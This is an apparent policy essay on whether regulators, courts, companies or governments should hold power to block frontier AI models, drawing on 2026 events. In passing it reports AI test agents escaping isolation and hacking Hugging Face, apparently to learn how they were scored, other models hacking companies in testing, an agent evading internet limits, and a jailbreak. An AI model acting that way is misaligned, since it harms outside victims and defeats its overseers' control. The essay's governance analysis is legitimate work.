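Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of centralising "very unclear". Their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but they present this as a rough note and list many ways they could be wrong. For instance, it might be impossible to secure several projects, or someone might find a robust way to keep a single project in check.

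Their conclusion does not count against a veto. Davidson has clarified that by "centralised" they mean that only one project does pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training a model. Rules that enforce safety practices or govern which new training runs may begin don't count as centralisation, and he thinks the best versions of a world with several projects would include them. The note itself suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of significantly more capable AI.

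It also contains an argument for giving a regulator more power. To keep one project from pulling so far ahead that nobody could catch it, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Somebody with authority over the leader would have to enforce those rules.

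A regulator with a veto can still centralise power by approving only one developer. It might do so unintentionally, by setting security standards that only the richest company can meet. Anyone reviewing the regulator's record should therefore count how many developers are still in business.

### What the European Union did with its powers

The European Union gained enforceable powers over general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, applies the higher of the two limits, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

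So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office, which enforces the Act, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The requests that followed in October concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had found three similar cases of its own. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these incidents as the first test of whether the EU would enforce its rules. The Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

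ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. No fine or restriction appears to have followed by early December.

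Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though the Act requires companies to report them. That supports Ball's worry that officials have too little information. But Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, so leaving the decision to the developers would not have solved the problem.

The Commission may not have authority over these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Act would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The companies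 could challenge that reading in court. If they won, the Commission would have little control over the internal use of models, such as the use in the running example.

Four months is too short to reveal much about abuse, and an official who planned to favour a company would be unlikely to start with a questionnaire. Still, the early record suggests a slow, poorly informed regulator much more than an overbearing one. The EU is also a less risky holder of this power than an American agency in one respect, because an American developer could leave the European market and keep both its home base and its largest group of customers.

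### When a company can subvert a court more easily than an inspector

Some opponents of a regulator would instead let people sue for the harm AI does to them. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), ask why Americans stopped relying on lawsuits to control big business. Between 1887 and 1917, regulators took over much of the policing of railways, food and medicines. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that as companies grew, they could more easily subvert the courts, by outspending the people who sued them or by corrupting judges.

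A simplified version of their model shows why size matters. Suppose a precaution costs a company *c* and lowers the chance of an accident by *p*. An accident causes harm *D*, and the court orders the company to pay for it. The company can escape the judgment by spending *X* on lawyers, delay and political pressure. It will choose the cheaper of paying and escaping, so it takes the precaution only if:

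*c* < *p* × min(*D*, *X*)

An inspector can instead check every year whether the company has taken the precaution and fine it *F* if it hasn't. If the inspector always catches a violation and subverting him also costs *X*, the company takes the precaution if:

*c* < min(*F*, *X*)

In an invented example, a precaution costs a company $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $20 million in harm a year, so it is worth taking. But if the company can escape a court judgment for $300 million, the precaution saves it only 1% of that, or $3 million a year, so it won't take it. The threat of a lawsuit would change that only if escaping the judgment cost more than $1 billion. A yearly fine of $12 million for skipping the precaution would be enough as long as subverting the inspector cost more than $10 million a year.

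The inspector needs less protection because a company has much less reason to cheat to avoid a small, certain fine than to avoid a rare, enormous judgment. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that courts can work where subversion is very expensive, and that regulators do better where it is moderately expensive. Where it is cheap, a company can subvert either, and society may do best to accept the harm.

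Frontier developers can afford good lawyers, which suggests that regulation should work better than lawsuits, but the model supports routine inspections and modest fines more clearly than it supports the power to block. The model is a case for small penalties, and refusing an AI system worth billions gives the developer as much reason to subvert the regulator as a huge judgment would. The developer may also need to capture only one agency, and only once. If capture cost $50 million and saved $10 million a year, it would pay for itself in five years. Lawsuits come before many judges and juries, and winning over one of them does little to influence the next.

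Liability has a limit too, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Several nonprofits quote this warning in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), where they ask a court to act before the harm occurs.

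### The suit to stop frontier development

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed the complaint in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). Nagle reports that the nonprofits want an immediate order that would stop the five companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. They also want the judge to forbid AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

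The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on a California law against unfair competition, which lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws. They also claim the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community at large. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing AGI at all and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The companies had not responded in court by 13 November.

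The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004 this law has required private plaintiffs, but not state attorneys general, to have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so the argument is serious.

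If private plaintiffs win under this law, the judge can order the companies to stop and to return money they took unfairly, but cannot award damages. A judge can also issue a temporary order before trial, after weighing who is likely to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. The plaintiffs would normally have to promise to compensate the companies, up to an amount the judge sets, if the order proved wrong. A nonprofit could hardly cover the losses from even a short freeze of five frontier developers. This is an access cost in Komesar's sense, and the people who bear it would gain only a tiny share of the benefit.

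Florida's case against OpenAI gives some idea of how quickly a court would act. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the state sued in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and limits on self-improving models.

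A full trial takes far longer. In 2000 Santa Clara County, California, sued makers of lead paint, and other counties and cities later joined it in arguing that the paint was a public nuisance. In 2014 the trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion for repairs. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. After 19 years, old houses still had lead paint to remove, but an AI model in dispute today would have been replaced many times in that period.

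Judges can also hinder safety measures. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September 2026, claiming that the companies broke antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down. A company facing both suits could be held liable for going too fast and for agreeing with its rivals to go slower.

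Giving a court this power creates little risk of concentrating it. A judge can't choose whom to target because she has to wait for someone to sue, and higher courts can reverse her. But until she rules, the developer keeps the final say. If the nonprofits won their freeze, she would also have to decide whether each new model was more capable than the last, perhaps for years and without an agency's testers. She would then hold much the same power that opponents of a regulator want Congress to withhold.

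## What frontier developers do with the decisions left to them

Unless a judge steps in, frontier developers decide which models to train and release, and who may use them. They made several of these decisions publicly in 2026. Some were cautious and expensive, and an opponent of the veto can fairly cite these as evidence that developers can be trusted with the final say. Testing that claim requires knowing who took part in the decisions and who could have stopped a bad one.

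### Who received the most capable models

Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. In April 2026 the company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

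OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It judged that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. The version it sold to the public refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Both decisions made sense on safety grounds, but they also let the companies choose who got an advantage. A bank on Anthropic's list could repair its systems weeks before one that was left out, and the excluded bank could only ask Anthropic to reconsider. A public agency that protected some banks and not others would have to answer to courts and the legislature.

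Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described this kind of arrangement before it was common. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides what each user may do with it. Shevlane anticipated the objection that this centralises power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. That answers the objection only if someone outside the company does set the rules. He also doubted that giving everyone the model would spread this power, because each user would be free to use the technology but would have no say over how others use it.

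Anthropic also had a policy, since reversed, of making some of Claude's answers worse without telling users. A developer can have a good reason for doing this, since attackers can learn from open refusals which requests to disguise. But a user who doesn't know that her answer was deliberately made worse can't object to the policy or switch to a competitor because of it.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

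After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that gave them access to tools.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This is some of the best evidence for trusting developers, because OpenAI held back a product it had planned to sell within weeks, before the public had used it and without an order from any regulator.

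UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model, postponed the full internal use of a frontier model, and suspended the general release of new ones. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News, although small-scale research continued.

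Tech Trenches is right that outsiders cannot check the dates, but it found some evidence that the delay is real. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month. American companies must publish this document before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches believes there was some delay because a company that lies in such a document risks legal penalties. Securities law can therefore help establish that a delay happened, but not whether it was long enough.

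The 14-day waiting period is harder to assess. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. If the company produced such a model every four months, it would spend about 12% of its time waiting. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would raise that to between half and three quarters. UNN attributes the shorter wait to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei says he may lengthen the wait, but Diario TI notes that he presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

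| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Who is known to have had some input | What an outsider could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | US officials, whom Anthropic briefed | Ask Anthropic for access |
| Limiting GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | OpenAI | The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model | Ask OpenAI for access |
| Silently degrading some answers | Anthropic | No outsider | Nothing, until she found out |
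| Pausing training | OpenAI | No outsider | Use another company's models |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its researchers | Use another company's models |
| Delaying training and adding a 14-day wait | Anthropic | No outsider | Sell her shares |

Outsiders could not appeal any of these decisions to an independent body set up to review them. Few people had reason to want an appeal because most of the decisions were cautious, but the companies would have been just as free to decide the other way.

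### A pause pledge and its removal

A company can try to reassure the public by promising in advance what it will do. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most capable models. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new condition for pausing may seldom be met, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

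Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. So the chief executive could not delete the pledge alone. But everyone with a formal role belonged to the company or its trust. If the pledge had been a statute, Congress would have had to repeal it by a public vote, and the companies' opponents could have lobbied against the repeal.

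Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. A company can evidently behave better than it has promised to. However, people who depend on that behaviour are still subject to the company's will, just as people in Pettit's example are subject to a doorkeeper who can close an open door whenever he likes.

### Rivals a few months behind

Defenders of private control rely on competition more than any other check. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their combined scores on a set of tests, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first in early September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone. While the lead is this small, a developer that mistreats its customers can lose them to a rival with a product almost as good.

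It is less clear whether competition makes developers more careful. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In its sequel, he describes an opposing "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

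OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising evaluators access similar to an employee's. But thezvi reports that neither company has fully delivered it, partly because doing so would expose trade secrets. He also suspects that some recruits praise whatever they think will get them hired.

The risk of concentrated power depends largely on whether rivals would catch up with a developer that tried to entrench itself. They might not if AI speeds up the leader's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

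Suppose a developer is three months ahead, and a model it keeps for itself lets it work twice as fast as its nearest rival for a year. In that year, it makes as much progress as the rival would in two, so its lead grows from three months to fifteen. If AI speeds up every company equally, the order stays the same and the gaps don't necessarily grow. Nobody knows which will happen. Rivals can't study a model that the developer never sells, so they may not realise how far behind they are.

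### Founders, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account could now own part of a frontier developer, but owning shares did not bring control. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale.

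Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that on general shareholder matters, the public's shares carry 49.9% of the votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single special share that carries the other 50.1%. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide any such matter even if every other shareholder objects. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that this power does not depend on the founders' economic stake, so they could keep it after selling most of their ordinary stock.

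Few companies have accepted limits comparable to Anthropic's. Its founders do not control the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace directors until the board is willing to do so. The directors also have a legal duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

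But it is hard to say who could overrule the trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement in early October, before the listing. The trustees elected their own successors, and the agreement governing the trust was not public. One of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The vacancy may not have affected any decision, but it shows that leaving one seat unfilled can remove the trust's majority.

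The listing left other gaps. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The company also set up a two-member safety and risk committee.

Even a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not have the final say. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, which belonged to a nonprofit and answered to no shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman without clearly explaining its reasons. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

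Ordinary shareholders are an even weaker check on entrenchment because they would usually profit from owning a company that nobody can challenge. They may object to safety measures that cost money, though they did not obviously do so in November, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so we can't tell how much of the rise had to do with safety.

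### What employees can refuse

Employees can be a powerful check on a developer because it cannot easily replace hundreds of skilled researchers at once. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against helping the US military analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra also seem to have influenced OpenAI's decision.

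In 2026 employees argued for slowing down in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A joint letter makes objecting safer because a company will find it harder to punish many people than one. It does not oblige the company to do anything, so its influence depends on whether the signatories would stop work or leave if the company ignored it.

Employees who resign from a frontier developer can give up a lot of money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs paying around $400,000, and employees who own stock also gain when its price rises. Until May 2024, OpenAI made some departing employees choose between promising not to criticise the company and risking the loss of stock they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California now protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but this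 doesn't reduce the money they would lose by resigning.

Employees may also side with the person who is accumulating power. At OpenAI in 2023, their threat to leave defeated the board and restored the chief executive. They may have been right to prefer him, but analysts can't assume that employees will act as a check on management. Their influence will also shrink if AI does more of the research, because management will need them less, just as a government with an automated army needs fewer willing soldiers.

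### How the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The people who could resist a developer first have to know what it is doing. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how they find out.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day.

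METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had therefore lost track of what its systems were doing, rather than concealed a plan of its own. The victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

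KTVU lists similar disclosures by other companies. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident in August. In September Google revealed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Publicity clearly did some good. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and without publicity the pauses in August and September might have been shorter or might not have happened. But a break-in has a victim outside the developer, and that victim may detect it and has every reason to complain. If a developer used a secret model to plan its lobbying or find weaknesses in its rivals, outsiders might not notice.

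### If a chief executive tried to entrench the company

Suppose the chief executive of a leading developer keeps its best model in-house. He uses it to speed up research, negotiate with suppliers and advise friendly politicians. None of this is illegal, and each step looks like good management. After two years, no rival can catch up, and the government depends on his systems.

Customers might unknowingly help him by buying the products that fund his research. Rivals would have the strongest motive to resist, but they would see only the models he chose to sell. State disclosure laws might produce a report on the model's safety risks without revealing his plan. Directors and trustees could stop him if somebody told them in time and they were willing to risk what happened to OpenAI's board. Much would therefore depend on whether the few employees who understood what he was doing would give up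 a lot of money to speak up.

A regulator that could block internal use might stop him earlier, if its inspectors knew about the model. But if he had already won over the officials, he would be in a stronger position than without a regulator, because they would not stop him and could hold back his rivals.

The defence of developers still has a lot in its favour. A company lacks the state's coercive powers and cannot ban its competitors. If it makes a foolish decision about one of its models, other companies can decide differently, whereas an agency's mistake may bind them all. None of the 2026 decisions looks like an attempt to seize power. A developer that wanted to dominate the industry above all else would hardly have given up months of its lead with Mythos. Several of these decisions are also better than those some agencies would have made.

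### Bostrom's case for widely held companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends private ownership more systematically in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that one or more companies should develop AGI, and that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them. He calls his model "very imperfect" and compares it with other imperfect models, as Komesar would.

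One alternative is a secret national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress barely supervised it, and even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it. Another is an international laboratory like CERN, where governments jointly run particle physics experiments. Bostrom thinks such a laboratory would be slow to set up and that its multinational staff would make secrets hard to protect. He also considers a body like Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose member countries held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment. This is closer to his own model, but he wants private investors too, because influential shareholders will resist a government that tries to seize the company.

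His reasons are mostly practical. Courts already know how to enforce property rights and company law, while a new international body would have to build trust from scratch. Countries that can invest in a foreign developer have a little less reason to race against it. When a company and a government each have substantial power, either can obstruct the other's abuses.

Bostrom also argues that a widely held company would be more representative than a project owned by the United States, which has only 4.2% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and calculates 0.96 for an American project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any.

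This advantage nearly disappears if founders keep control. Suppose a handful of people hold a share *s* of the votes, and the remaining votes are spread across the world with a Gini coefficient of *g*. The coefficient for all the votes is then approximately:

*G* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)

Using Anthropic's 50.1% for *s* and Bostrom's 0.90 to 0.92 for *g* gives 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as for the American project. The calculation generously assumes that the public's shares are as widely spread as shares in general, and it leaves out the trust's power over the board. It also hides a large difference, since around 340 million people have an equal say in the American project, while seven people at Anthropic have more than half the votes on general matters.

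Bostrom notes that controlling stakes in Meta and in Google's parent company are also closely held. He allows for shares with extra votes but would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. His argument therefore supports changing how frontier developers are owned more than it defends how they were owned in 2026.

He takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. Competition lowers prices and limits what any one company can do, but a leading company with rivals close behind may feel unable to stop and fix a dangerous model. Anthropic's rewritten pause policy is an example. A single company could pause more easily, but its customers would have nowhere else to go.

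### Karpf's objection to letting developers set the pace

Karpf, who studies technology and politics, was responding to Amodei's September essay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI, but observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects the company to revise any proposal that hinders it. The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy supports that prediction, but the delay in November is some evidence against it.

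Karpf is most persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that support, he argues, an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry pays evaluators the same as its own staff, they depend on its money. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

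Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had been asking since June for the government to have the power to block models. Karpf could reply, as Le Pogam does, that the companies would write the rules to suit themselves. That is a reason for Congress to draft the law without relying on Anthropic, but it does not show that the power to block models is a bad idea.

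Karpf's argument also depends on the government enforcing the rules honestly. He mentions that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Giving officials another power may achieve little if they won't use the ones they have, and it may do damage if they use their powers to punish companies they dislike.

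Bostrom and Karpf disagree about how far to trust private companies, but both would keep a public check on developers. In Bostrom's model, the government gives up some of its power to seize or specially tax a developer, but it can still block unsafe products and halt work on more advanced models until they meet safety standards. So someone who shares his preference for private ownership still has a reason to grant the veto.

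## Governments that act without a safety law, at home and abroad

A government without a safety law still buys software, controls exports and prepares for war, and officials can use the powers that go with these tasks against an AI developer. The US government did so twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. Withholding a regulator's veto would leave these powers in place, although opponents of the veto often present the choice as one between public and private power. The danger from improvised uses of these powers belongs in *W*, the total concentration risk if Congress withholds the veto. It also belongs in *G*, except where a safety law would replace or limit the powers.

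### Four powers that need no safety law

The simplest tool a government has without a safety law is procurement. A department can refuse to buy a developer's products and forbid its contractors to use them in government work. Export controls require a company to get a licence before certain technology reaches foreigners. Emergency production law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Officials can also apply informal pressure through threats or promises, without issuing an order.

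| Power | Legal basis in the United States | Who decides | What review exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Two statutes on risks in the government's supply chain | The head of the department that is buying | The supplier can sue |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Emergency production law | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president, who can delegate to departments | Courts, and Congress when it renews the act |
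| Informal pressure | None needed | Any official with something to give or withhold | A suit, if the company can prove coercion |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president collect information from industry and make companies fill defence orders ahead of other customers. President Joe Biden relied on the act in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) to make developers report on their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts. The act is better suited to compelling production than to stopping it, so it would be more useful to an official who wanted a developer's computing power for government projects than to one who wanted to keep a model off the market.

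Informal pressure is the hardest of the four to review. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing opinions the officials dislike. But a developer that sues has to prove the threat, and it may need the same officials' goodwill for its next contract or licence.

### How the Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had far stronger safeguards against use in hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter restricting foreigners' access to both. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on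 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

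Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. A company's tests of its own defence deserve some suspicion, but Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's assessment came after the order, and it doesn't show what CAISI had advised beforehand.

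The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also refuses harmless programming requests more often than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. A regulator that had to hold a hearing first might have taken longer to get the same result.

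Few people had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but the bureau can require a licence without them by sending a company a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted this letter and said it followed from the department's own evaluation of the risks.

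Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

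### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order is lawful on this basis only if typing a question into Fable 5 and reading the answer counts as a release of the model to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. The user never sees the weights or the code, and the Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

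The government's best reply is that letting foreign companies use a model gives away part of the technology if they can copy its abilities through distillation. Distillation means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though an expert can work backwards from it to something like the original code. According to the Harvard essay, it is therefore doubtful that distillation should count either. The essay also points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to every foreigner in the world.

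Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the authority plausible. A model's answer might be controlled technology if it told someone how to build a cyber weapon. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the broader argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the sort of thing they are meant to control. But the House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

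No court settled the question. Legion, an American startup that makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, sued the US government on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once the government withdrew the order.

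Legion might well have lost. The export statute exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, describes such suits as unlikely to succeed. An official can also withdraw an order before a judge rules, then issue another.

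### The Department of War and Anthropic's two restrictions

The earlier dispute began over a contract worth up to $200 million. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

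Anthropic won under one of them. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation before her was illegal. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. The designation had required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with the company, which goes far beyond a customer choosing another supplier. The judge also found that the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, an error Anthropic could easily have corrected.

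Anthropic lost under the other statute on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the department's systems and from its contractors' work for the department. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that its motives did not matter.

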